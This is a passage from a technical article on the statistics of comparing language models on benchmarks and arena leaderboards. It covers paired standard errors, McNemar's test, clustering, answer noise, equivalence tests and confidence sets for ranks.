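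This makes percentages from datasets of different sizes hard to compare. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust, at 2.7% of votes, because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. Its small size also contributes, because for equally significant leads, a dataset with 3,355 votes would need about four times as large a share of votes as one with 57,477.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also studied the effect of adding or flipping votes. On the same 57,477 votes, flipping three was enough to change the top model. They then tried to move the lower of two neighboring models up until its interval was entirely above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order of the estimates alone. In five of the seven datasets, they could not do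 it by adding votes, even when they added 5% of the original number. Flipping existing votes worked in all seven, and 12 flips were enough in the dataset of 57,477 votes. Requiring separate intervals therefore makes manipulation harder but does not rule it out.

Removing a model can also reorder the rest. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the same dataset, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, we could still estimate the same differences in ability from the remaining votes, only less precisely. Some of these changes may be noise among models of similar ability, but large changes are a reason to check whether the formula fits.

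Collecting more votes does not correct the estimated abilities if the formula omits an important influence. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) simulated contests with a home advantage. When the analysis ignored that advantage, the largest error in the abilities did not shrink as the number of contestants grew. The error did shrink when the analysis included the advantage. In an arena, an answer's style, such as its length and formatting, can have a similar influence, and Arena-Rank can adjust for style by including it in the formula.

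Such adjustments cannot make the voters representative. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may differ from those in professional work. A narrow interval for the difference between two models shows that these voters prefer one model on these prompts, but people with different needs may prefer the other.

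## Comparing two models on the same questions

A vote compares two models directly, but a benchmark chart usually shows a separate score for each model, even when all the models answered the same questions. An analyst who has the individual answers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and test the average difference. This paired comparison often detects leads that are missed by comparing each model's separate confidence interval. The standard error of the average difference depends on how the analyst defines "better".

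### Three claims about a lead

"A is better than B" could mean that A does better on exactly these 200 questions, that it would do better on other questions like them, or that it has a higher ability θ. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the first two meanings. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all the questions that might have been included.

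Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. If A and B always repeated their answers, A's lead of 12 percentage points on these questions would be exact and need no significance test. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to generalized accuracy, because another set might have suited B better. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that benchmark accuracy is enough when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public. On most benchmarks, people care about the skill behind the answers, which generalized accuracy measures.

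Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models could therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on questions like them. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

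The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from generalized linear mixed models. In their simplest form, these are Rasch models in which the questions' difficulties come from a normal distribution. Generalized accuracy is then the average chance of success over that distribution. On both real and simulated data, well-specified mixed models gave estimates close to the plain averages, with less uncertainty. The simulations are the stronger evidence that the narrower intervals are right, because nobody knows a real language model's true generalized accuracy. The extra precision depends on the mixed model's assumptions, so it may be illusory if the formula fits the data badly.

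A claim about ability is broader than a claim about either kind of accuracy. If the item response formula is right, A's advantage in θ also applies to questions much easier or harder than those on the benchmark.

### The paired standard error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formulas for comparing language models on generalized accuracy. Miller assumes that the benchmark's questions are a random sample from a larger, unseen population. In practice people write and select the questions, so that population consists of the questions that the same process might have produced.

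Let A<sub>j</sub> and B<sub>j</sub> be the two models' scores on question j, and let D<sub>j</sub> = A<sub>j</sub> − B<sub>j</sub>. The variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{n}}$$

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. In that case, an unpaired comparison overstates the uncertainty of the difference because it leaves the covariance out.

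The totals for A and B in the running example do not determine the covariance. Suppose their answers coincide as follows:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| A wrong | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The variance of A's scores is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210, and the variance of B's is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244. On half the questions, both models are right, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.094 and the correlation is 0.42.

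| Comparison | Variance per question | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's lead (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.454 | 4.8 | 2.7 to 21.3 | 2.5 |
| Paired | 0.266 | 3.6 | 4.9 to 19.1 | 3.3 |

To get the same precision from an unpaired comparison, the analyst would need about 340 questions instead of 200.

Miller uses two invented models, Dreadnought and Galleon, to show how such intervals can change the reading of a results table. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on the coding test HumanEval and by 2.7 points on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points, because MATH has 5,000 questions. HumanEval has 164, and MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of only 250.

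Miller recommends publishing the correlation between two models' scores along with their standard errors. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error, √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2r·SE<sub>A</sub>·SE<sub>B</sub>), without seeing the individual answers.

### McNemar's test

When answers are simply right or wrong, Quinn McNemar's test of 1947 uses only the questions on which exactly one model is right. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. If the two models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that is right. Given the total b + c, the count b therefore has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

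$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{40-16}{\sqrt{56}}=3.2$$

The P value is 0.001. The paired z is 3.3, slightly higher than the z from McNemar's test, because its variance is calculated using the observed lead, while McNemar's is calculated as if there were no true lead.

Because b is a whole number, the normal curve is only an approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. For A and B, the corrected statistic is 23²/56 = 9.4, with a P value of 0.002. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which here describes the number of heads in 56 tosses of a fair coin, also gives 0.002.

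The 144 questions on which A and B agree affect the size of A's lead but not the result of the test. Adding 10,000 questions that both models answered correctly would shrink the lead from 12 points to 0.24 and leave the P value unchanged.

If a leaderboard publishes only the totals, analysts can still calculate the possible range of z. If A answers 140 questions correctly and B answers 116, the number that only B answers correctly can be anything from 0 to 60. McNemar's z is 4.9 if that number is 0 and 2.0 if it is 60, so A's lead is significant at the 5% level even in the least favorable case, though barely.

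### Why pairing adds little to a comparison of abilities

Earlier calculations for A and B assumed that all 200 questions were equally difficult and that the models' answers were independent. Under those assumptions, the number of questions that both models answer correctly should be about 81. It is 100, which is almost six standard deviations higher, so the assumptions must be wrong.

Differences in difficulty can explain the agreement. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the models' answers are independent within each half.

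| | 100 easy questions | 100 hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected correct answers | 97 | 43 | 140 |
| B's expected correct answers | 93 | 23 | 116 |
| Expected number both get right | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both models do better on the easy half of the benchmark, so their scores are correlated across questions. The paired test on accuracies removes this shared variation by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question.

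Item response theory removes the variation due to question difficulty in another way, by including each question's difficulty in the predicted chance of success. With difficulties of −1.88 and 1.88 in the Rasch model, A's estimated ability is 1.60 (standard error 0.19) and B's is 0.68 (0.20). Once the difficulties are known, the errors of these two estimates are independent, so pairing would not reduce the standard error of their difference any further. The difference is 0.92 with a standard error of 0.28, which gives a z of 3.3, the same as in the paired test on accuracies.

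The earlier comparison of abilities gave a z of only 2.5 because it treated differences in difficulty between questions as random noise. It also put A's lead at 0.52 logits instead of 0.92. Mixing easy and hard questions flattens the curve of average success against ability, so the same gap in accuracy implies a larger gap in ability.

McNemar's test and the Rasch model are closely related. In the Rasch model, the ratio of A's odds of success to B's is the same on every question, because the difficulty cancels. When only one model is right, this ratio is also the odds that it is A. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference in ability, so an analyst can estimate that difference without estimating any difficulties. The estimate here is ln(40/16) = 0.92, with a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/16) = 0.30. The resulting z of 3.1 is slightly lower than it would be if the difficulties were known.

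Pairing can still improve a comparison of abilities if the models share mistakes that difficulty does not explain. For example, two versions of one model may have learned the same false fact. Wang suggests that language models resemble each other because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. If A and B were both right on 108 questions instead of 100, with the same totals on each half, McNemar's z would rise to 3.8. The usual item response calculation would still give a z of 3.3 because it uses only the totals.

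To include shared mistakes in the Rasch comparison, an analyst can estimate the covariance of the two ability estimates as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_A,\hat\theta_B)\approx\frac{\sum_j (A_j-P_{Aj})(B_j-P_{Bj})}{I_A\,I_B}$$

where P<sub>Aj</sub> and P<sub>Bj</sub> are the models' chances of success on question j, and I<sub>A</sub> and I<sub>B</sub> are the Fisher information about each ability. In this case the covariance is 0.012 and z rises to 4.0. Ignoring shared mistakes usually makes the test too cautious, which is a less serious error than declaring false differences.

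### Questions that come in groups

Both the paired standard error and McNemar's test assume that the questions are independent of each other. When several questions share a passage or template, analysts can add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. Miller gives this formula for a paired comparison:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{j\text{ in group}}(D_j-\bar D)\Big)^2}$$

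Here D̄ is the average difference. Miller measured the effect of grouping on the scores of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each text, and MGSM includes each question in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
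| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions measured a model's score only as precisely as about 1,000 independent questions would. This ratio applies to one model's score and may be quite different for a comparison of two models. A confusing passage that lowers both models' scores equally has no effect on the difference between them, but a passage on a subject that only one model handles well changes it. Analysts therefore have to calculate the clustered standard error from the differences between the two models' scores on each question.

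When questions come in groups of equal size m, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. If A and B's 200 questions came from 50 passages with four questions each, and their differences had a correlation of 0.1 within a passage, the variance would be 1.3 times as large. The paired z would fall from 3.3 to 2.9.

This correction becomes unreliable with only a few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to generate many versions of each grade-school mathematics problem. The table shows results for one small mathematics model. The last column uses a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

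| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage with template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

In the same study, a bootstrap that resampled software repositories had zero coverage when all 40 programming tasks came from a single repository, because it had only one group to resample. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier data that cover more groups and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. On the GSM-Symbolic samples with repeated templates, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. Qiu tested scores of single models. Comparing two models would require earlier data that show how much differences between models vary from group to group.

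Clustering also matters for McNemar's test. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of turning written instructions into workflows, using 635 rules from a smaller number of scenarios. The scores of individual methods were uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way, so the paper rightly recommends paired comparisons over checking whether intervals overlap. Its intervals allow for clustering by scenario, but its exact McNemar test treats the 635 rules as independent. The largest gain, 24.3 points for GPT-5.3-chat, may well be real, but its P value of below 0.001 is probably too small if rules in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

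### Asking the same question more than once

A language model that samples its answers at random may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Wang separates this answer noise from question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the models' answers to each question are independent, the variance of a paired difference based on one answer per question is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\operatorname{Var}_j(P_{Aj}-P_{Bj})+\operatorname{E}_j\big[P_{Aj}(1-P_{Aj})\big]+\operatorname{E}_j\big[P_{Bj}(1-P_{Bj})\big]$$

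The first term is the question noise, and the other two are the answer noise of A and B. With the easy and hard questions described above, the three terms are 0.006, 0.137 and 0.122, so answer noise makes up 98% of the variance. Averaging each model's scores over ten answers to every question would reduce the standard error of A's lead from 3.6 points to 1.3.

The same table of 200 answers could come from two models that never change their answers when asked again. All the variance would then be question noise, and repeating the questions would not reduce it. An analyst needs some repeated answers to find out which case applies.

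Wang measured both kinds of noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings and found that answer noise was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. The next table shows how large a lead a typical model needs to be significantly better on HumanEval's 164 programming problems when accuracy is about 50%.

| Analysis | Lead needed for P < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 |
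| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 |

Pairing mainly reduces question noise, and averaging reduces answer noise, so using both helps far more than using either alone. For example, Wang compared two training runs of a model on 500 software-engineering tasks. The paired z was 1.7 with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. However, the averaged result describes that stretch of training, not the final checkpoint alone.

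Wang also found a rule of thumb for one answer per question: the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. In the running example these are 3.6 and 3.2 points. To derive the rule, suppose a model's chances of success on different questions follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is its overall accuracy. The total variance of its scores is then p(1 − p), and half of this is answer noise. If two models have the same chance of success as each other on every question, the question noise cancels from their difference, and the answer noise from the two models adds up to p(1 − p). The rule fits many benchmarks, but Wang tested it only on questions with right or wrong answers and did not adjust for clustering.

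Miller advises against setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, as some evaluators do to reduce noise. If a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the total variance is 1/4, of which question noise is only 1/12. At zero temperature, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The total is still 1/4, but it is now all question noise, which repeated answers cannot reduce. Wang found a similar pattern on the coding benchmark CRUXEval, where question noise made up most of the noise at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise made up most of it at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

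The balance also varies between tasks. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On "Formal Fallacies", they answered each question less consistently, and their performance varied less between questions. Asking each question more times should therefore help more on Formal Fallacies, and adding questions should help more on Penguins in a Table.

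The order of models on a leaderboard can change just because their answers to the same questions vary from one attempt to the next. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on four mathematics benchmarks of 30 questions each, collecting 80 answers per question from each model. They then ranked the models using only one answer per question. On HMMT'25, the hardest benchmark, the best ranking methods had an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the ranking based on all 80 answers, which means that about 20 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order.

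Evaluators often measure answer noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and calculating the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions and found that the variance estimated this way was about 500 times as variable as an estimate based on how much the scores on each question vary between runs. The per-question estimate is better, but it assumes that attempts at different questions are independent. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than such simple statistical models predict, especially for agents, so evaluators should also check how much the total scores vary between complete runs.

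#### Planning the number of questions

Miller's formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs combines both kinds of noise:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here δ is the true lead to detect, ω² is the question noise, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the answer noise of models A and B, and K is the number of answers per question. The constants give 80% power at the 5% significance level.

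In Miller's example, there is no answer noise, and two models' chances of success are evenly spread between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Using ω² = 1/9, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point lead takes 969 questions. The correct value at that correlation is 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. If each model gives one randomly sampled answer per question, answer noise adds 1/3 to the variance, and about 3,630 questions are needed. With ten answers per question, about 1,020 are needed.

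### Prompts, judges and test harnesses

Repeated answers to the same prompt do not show how the result would change with another wording or another judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much such choices contribute to uncertainty. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included these sources. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, where language models judge the responses, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 44%, while prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%.

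Adding more questions does not reduce the error that comes from using a single judge and prompt. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena data, Messing calculated intervals from one judge and one prompt. As the number of matches grew, the intervals narrowed around that judge's average rather than the average over all the judges and prompts, so their coverage fell to 78% with 2,000 matches.

These percentages do not apply directly to a comparison of two models. If the same strict judge marks both models, both scores fall and the effect cancels from their difference. The remaining error comes from judges who favor one of the models, for example because they like its style. Messing acknowledges that the framework does not currently capture such interactions between judges and models.

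Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The intervals on its leaderboard account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing's analysis gives wider intervals, which account for the choice of tasks and of harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. These intervals overlap for all 16 pairs. Some models do relatively better with one harness than another, and Messing estimates the standard deviation of this effect at 3.5 points.

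If an evaluator tests two models with one harness but wants to know which is better across harnesses, this effect alone gives the difference a standard error of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. A lead of less than 10 points would then not be significant, however many tasks the models attempted. An evaluator who will always use the same harness can ignore this effect. Similarly, intervals based on reruns are appropriate for accuracy on the benchmark itself but too narrow for a claim about other tasks.

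### Small benchmarks

The usual paired interval depends on the central limit theorem, which makes the average difference approximately normal when there are many questions. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of answers to between 3 and 100 questions, from models with known accuracies. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, they contained it much less often. If a model answers everything correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

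For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for percentages, or a Bayesian interval. For paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods came close to the intended coverage in simulations of small benchmarks. Those simulations gave the Bayesian methods an advantage, because the accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the methods used as a prior. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

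A paired comparison of right and wrong answers depends on the number of questions on which the models disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 problems. The new method alone succeeds on eight, and the old one alone succeeds on one. The usual paired interval gives a z of 2.7 and a P value of 0.006, while the exact McNemar test gives a P value of 0.039. If two models disagree on five questions or fewer, the exact test cannot reach the 5% level even if the same model is right on all of them.

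Another approach uses results from related benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software developed at the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical models, which estimate scores on several groups of tasks together and pull each group's estimate towards the others. The software is intended to work even for evaluations with 20 or fewer results. Combining benchmarks this way can stabilize noisy estimates, but it also makes the result for one small benchmark depend partly on how similar the benchmarks are.

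Free software now makes the exact tests easy to run. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that takes a table of scores for each question and offers McNemar's test, a bootstrap that resamples groups, and a permutation test. The permutation test randomly swaps the two models' scores on each question and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. For right-or-wrong answers, trying every possible combination of swaps gives the same P value as the exact McNemar test.

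Chandrahas also reanalyzed a published comparison of nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant after a correction for testing all 36 pairs. The answers to individual questions were not public, so the tests were unpaired. One of the three gaps was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o, which had a z of 2.2 before correction. If the two models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would give a z of 3.1. The lack of published answers may therefore explain why some of these models appear tied.

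### Differences that matter and differences that do not

Paired tests on large benchmarks can detect very small leads. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead of half a percentage point, or about 70 questions, is statistically significant for two models that score about 90% on MMLU. A lead that small might matter to a developer choosing between two training methods, but few users would notice it.

An analyst can test whether a lead is large enough to matter by checking whether the whole confidence interval lies above a chosen minimum. A leads B by 12 points, with an interval of 4.9 to 19.1. This shows that A is better, but not quite that it is better by at least five points.

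The size of a lead in accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the questions. A leads by 4 points on the easy questions described above and by 20 on the hard ones, although the difference in ability is 0.92 logits on both. A user whose tasks are mostly easy would gain little by choosing A.

To claim that two models are equally good, an analyst needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least some margin. The analyst usually runs two one-sided 5% tests, one to rule out a lead of that size for the first model and one to rule it out for the second. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because a true difference can lie beyond only one end of that range, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

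Suppose that only B is right on 28 of the 200 questions and only C is right on 22. B leads by three points, and the 90% interval runs from C leading by 2.8 points to B leading by 8.8. The difference is not significant by McNemar's test (z = 0.85), but there are also too few questions to establish that the models are equivalent within a margin of five points.

Luettgau and colleagues list complete overlap of two credible intervals as evidence of equivalence. Imprecise measurement makes this criterion easier to meet, because intervals from a very small benchmark are wide and may overlap completely even when one model is much better. An equivalence test, by contrast, is less likely to find two models equivalent when the evaluation is less precise.

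*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses equivalence tests to judge whether further training has changed a model's behavior. Kaplan fixes the equivalence margin in advance and, when no change appears, reports how large a change the test could have missed. Each test also compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise. Evaluators could run this same-model check before comparing models on a leaderboard.

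The analyst has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is always possible to find one wide enough to show equivalence. With a margin of nine points, B and C would count as equivalent, although B might still be almost nine points better. Narrow margins require many questions. If B and C were truly equal and disagreed on a quarter of the questions, an equivalence test would need about 860 questions for 80% power with a margin of five points, and about 5,400 with a margin of two.

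## Ranking many models at once

A test for a single pair has a 5% chance of a false claim if the two models are equally good. But people who read a leaderboard compare every model with every other, so the chance of at least one false claim (the family-wise error rate) can be much larger.

### How false separations accumulate

Suppose 70 equally good models have independent ability estimates with equal standard errors. They form 70 × 69/2 = 2,415 pairs. The probability that the 95% intervals of any one pair don't overlap is 0.0056, so we should expect this to happen for about 13 pairs, even though no model is better than another.

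If every model has the same standard error s, we can find the chance that at least one pair of intervals doesn't overlap by looking only at the highest and lowest estimates, because if their intervals overlap, so do all the others. These two intervals separate when the estimates are more than 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s, apart. Tukey's studentized range distribution describes how large the gap between the highest and lowest estimates tends to be when all the models are equally good. The last column below gives the gap, in standard errors, that equally good models exceed 5% of the time.

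| Models | Pairs | Expected false separations | Chance of at least one | Gap exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 2.77 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.06 | 4.4% | 3.86 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.08 | 6.2% | 4.03 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 15% | 4.47 |
| 20 | 190 | 1.1 | 38% | 5.01 |
| 70 | 2,415 | 13 | 92% | 5.86 |

The non-overlap rule requires a gap of 3.92 standard errors. Keeping the family-wise error rate below 5% takes a gap of 3.86 standard errors for five models and 4.03 for six, so the rule is strict enough for up to five models but not for six.

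That limit applies when the errors are independent. If every pair of models had accuracies on the same questions that were correlated at 0.42, as A's and B's are, the rule would be safe for about two dozen models. Estimates of Bradley-Terry abilities that sum to zero have negatively correlated errors, and the family-wise error rate is already about 6% with three models.

Real models differ in ability, so a chart of 70 of them should have fewer than 13 false separations. False separations are most likely where many models have similar abilities, as they often do near the top of the chart.

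### Stricter tests for every pair

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It works no matter how the errors depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Models A, B and C form three pairs, so a difference is significant only if its P value is at most 0.05/3, or 0.017. A's leads over C (P = 0.002) and B (P = 0.013) are both significant. If the three models were part of a leaderboard of 70, the threshold would be 0.00002, and neither lead would be significant.

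Holm's method is less strict. The analyst sorts the P values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that is above its threshold. If the P value for A and B had been 0.02, the claim would have failed under Bonferroni's method but passed under Holm's.

To see why Holm's method works, suppose m<sub>0</sub> of the comparisons are between equally good models. At the first false claim, all m<sub>0</sub> of these comparisons are still on the list, so the P value behind that claim is at most 0.05/m<sub>0</sub>. The chance that any of the m<sub>0</sub> P values is that small is at most 5%.

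A ranking also needs the direction of each difference to be right, but this argument covers only false claims that two equal models differ, not claims that the worse of two unequal models is better. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, note that statisticians know little about how well stepwise methods like Holm's control errors about direction. Simultaneous confidence intervals avoid the problem, because an interval that contains the true difference cannot lie entirely on the wrong side of zero.

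Tukey's method gives such intervals for all pairs when the errors are equal and independent. It is slightly less strict than Bonferroni because it uses the exact distribution of the largest gap. The next table shows how far apart two estimates must be, in multiples of s<sub>D</sub>, the standard error of the difference.

| Models | Bonferroni | Tukey |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
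| 10 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| 70 | 4.26 | 4.15 |

On 200 questions like those in the running example, a lead would have to be about 0.87 logits to be statistically significant when comparing all pairs among 70 models, versus 0.41 for a single pair chosen in advance. Detecting a lead of the same size would take about 4.5 times as many questions with all 70 models as with the single pair. For non-overlapping bars to be a valid test for all 2,415 pairs, each bar would have to extend 2.93 standard errors either way, which is a 99.7% interval.

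#### Intervals from a bootstrap maximum

On most leaderboards, some models have larger standard errors than others, and the errors are correlated. Mogstad and colleagues therefore replace Tukey's table with a threshold calculated from the data. The analyst first estimates every ability and the standard error s<sub>jk</sub> of every difference. The next step is to re-estimate the abilities from a bootstrap sample of questions, keeping all the models' answers to each question together. The analyst then finds the pair whose difference has changed the most, relative to its standard error:

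$$T^*=\max_{j,k}\frac{\left|(\hat\theta_j^*-\hat\theta_k^*)-(\hat\theta_j-\hat\theta_k)\right|}{s_{jk}}$$

Here the stars mark estimates from the bootstrap sample. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the analyst takes the 95th percentile of T* as the threshold c. The interval for each pair is

$$\hat\theta_j-\hat\theta_k\ \pm\ c\,s_{jk}$$

In large samples, there is about a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain their true differences. Resampling whole questions preserves the correlations, so the analyst does not have to assume independence. If the estimates are jointly normal, drawing errors from their estimated covariance matrix gives the same threshold with less computing.

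Fewer comparisons need a smaller correction. A developer who compares one new model with 69 others tests 69 pairs instead of all 2,415, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 4.26 to 3.38. Someone choosing between five models can correct for just ten pairs, but must name the five before seeing the results.

### From certified differences to a range of ranks

A model's rank is one plus the number of models with greater ability. Simultaneous intervals for its differences from the others give a range of possible ranks. An interval entirely above zero certifies a win, and one entirely below zero certifies a loss. For a model with W certified wins and L certified losses among M models, the rank confidence set is

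$$\{L+1,\ L+2,\ \ldots,\ M-W\}$$

If every interval contains its true difference, every certified win and loss is correct. A model with L certified losses and W certified wins among M models then has at least L models truly better than it and at least W truly worse, so its rank is between L + 1 and M − W. Since the intervals are all correct together at least 95% of the time, this rank set contains the true rank at least that often. Covering one model's rank requires the intervals to hold together only for its M − 1 comparisons, while covering all the ranks at once requires them to hold together for every pair.

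With Tukey's threshold for three models, A has two certified wins, and B and C each have one certified loss. A therefore ranks first, and B and C could each rank second or third.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults. Trenton has the third-highest estimate. It is certified worse than Linton and better than Albany, but it could rank above or below Gordon and Jordan, so its rank set runs from 2 to 4. Albany is certified worse than three areas, so its rank set is 4 to 5.

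The rank sets for Trenton and Albany both include rank 4, although Trenton is certified better than Albany. Trenton is fourth only if Gordon and Jordan are both better than it, and Albany is fourth only if Jordan is worse than Albany, so they cannot both be fourth. Overlapping rank sets are therefore not evidence of a tie.

#### Starting from individual intervals

*A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations* (Klein, Wright and Wieczorek, 2020) gets rank sets from an interval for each population rather than from differences between populations. The intervals are made wide enough that, with the required probability, all of them contain their true values at once. Each population's set of possible ranks then depends on how many of the other intervals lie entirely above or below its own.

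Klein and colleagues ranked the 50 states and Washington, DC by average commuting time at a joint confidence level of 90%. With the Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 3.10 standard errors either way, compared with 1.645 for an ordinary 90% interval. Alabama's interval ran from 23.5 to 24.3 minutes. Twenty states' intervals lay entirely below it and 18 entirely above, so Alabama's rank, counted from the shortest commute, was between 21 and 33. They warn against using the result to compare two particular states. For example, Delaware's estimated rank of 36 is outside Alabama's range, but the two states' commuting-time intervals overlap.

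This approach is stricter than one based on differences. With equal, independent errors and a 95% level, it requires a gap between two estimates that is 26% larger than Tukey's method requires for nine populations, and 16% larger for 51. *Comparing Methods for Constructing Confidence Regions for Rankings* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, reports a simulation consistent with this. Sets based on differences were narrower, but their advantage was much smaller with 51 populations than with nine. Mogstad and colleagues found a larger advantage in their simulations. Positively correlated errors should increase the advantage.

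Gao, Shen and Zhang proved in 2021 that Bradley-Terry estimates from votes are approximately normal even when each contestant meets only a small share of the others. They use this result to calculate intervals for individual ranks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) groups Gao, Shen and Zhang's method with that of Klein and colleagues, because both start from intervals for individual abilities.

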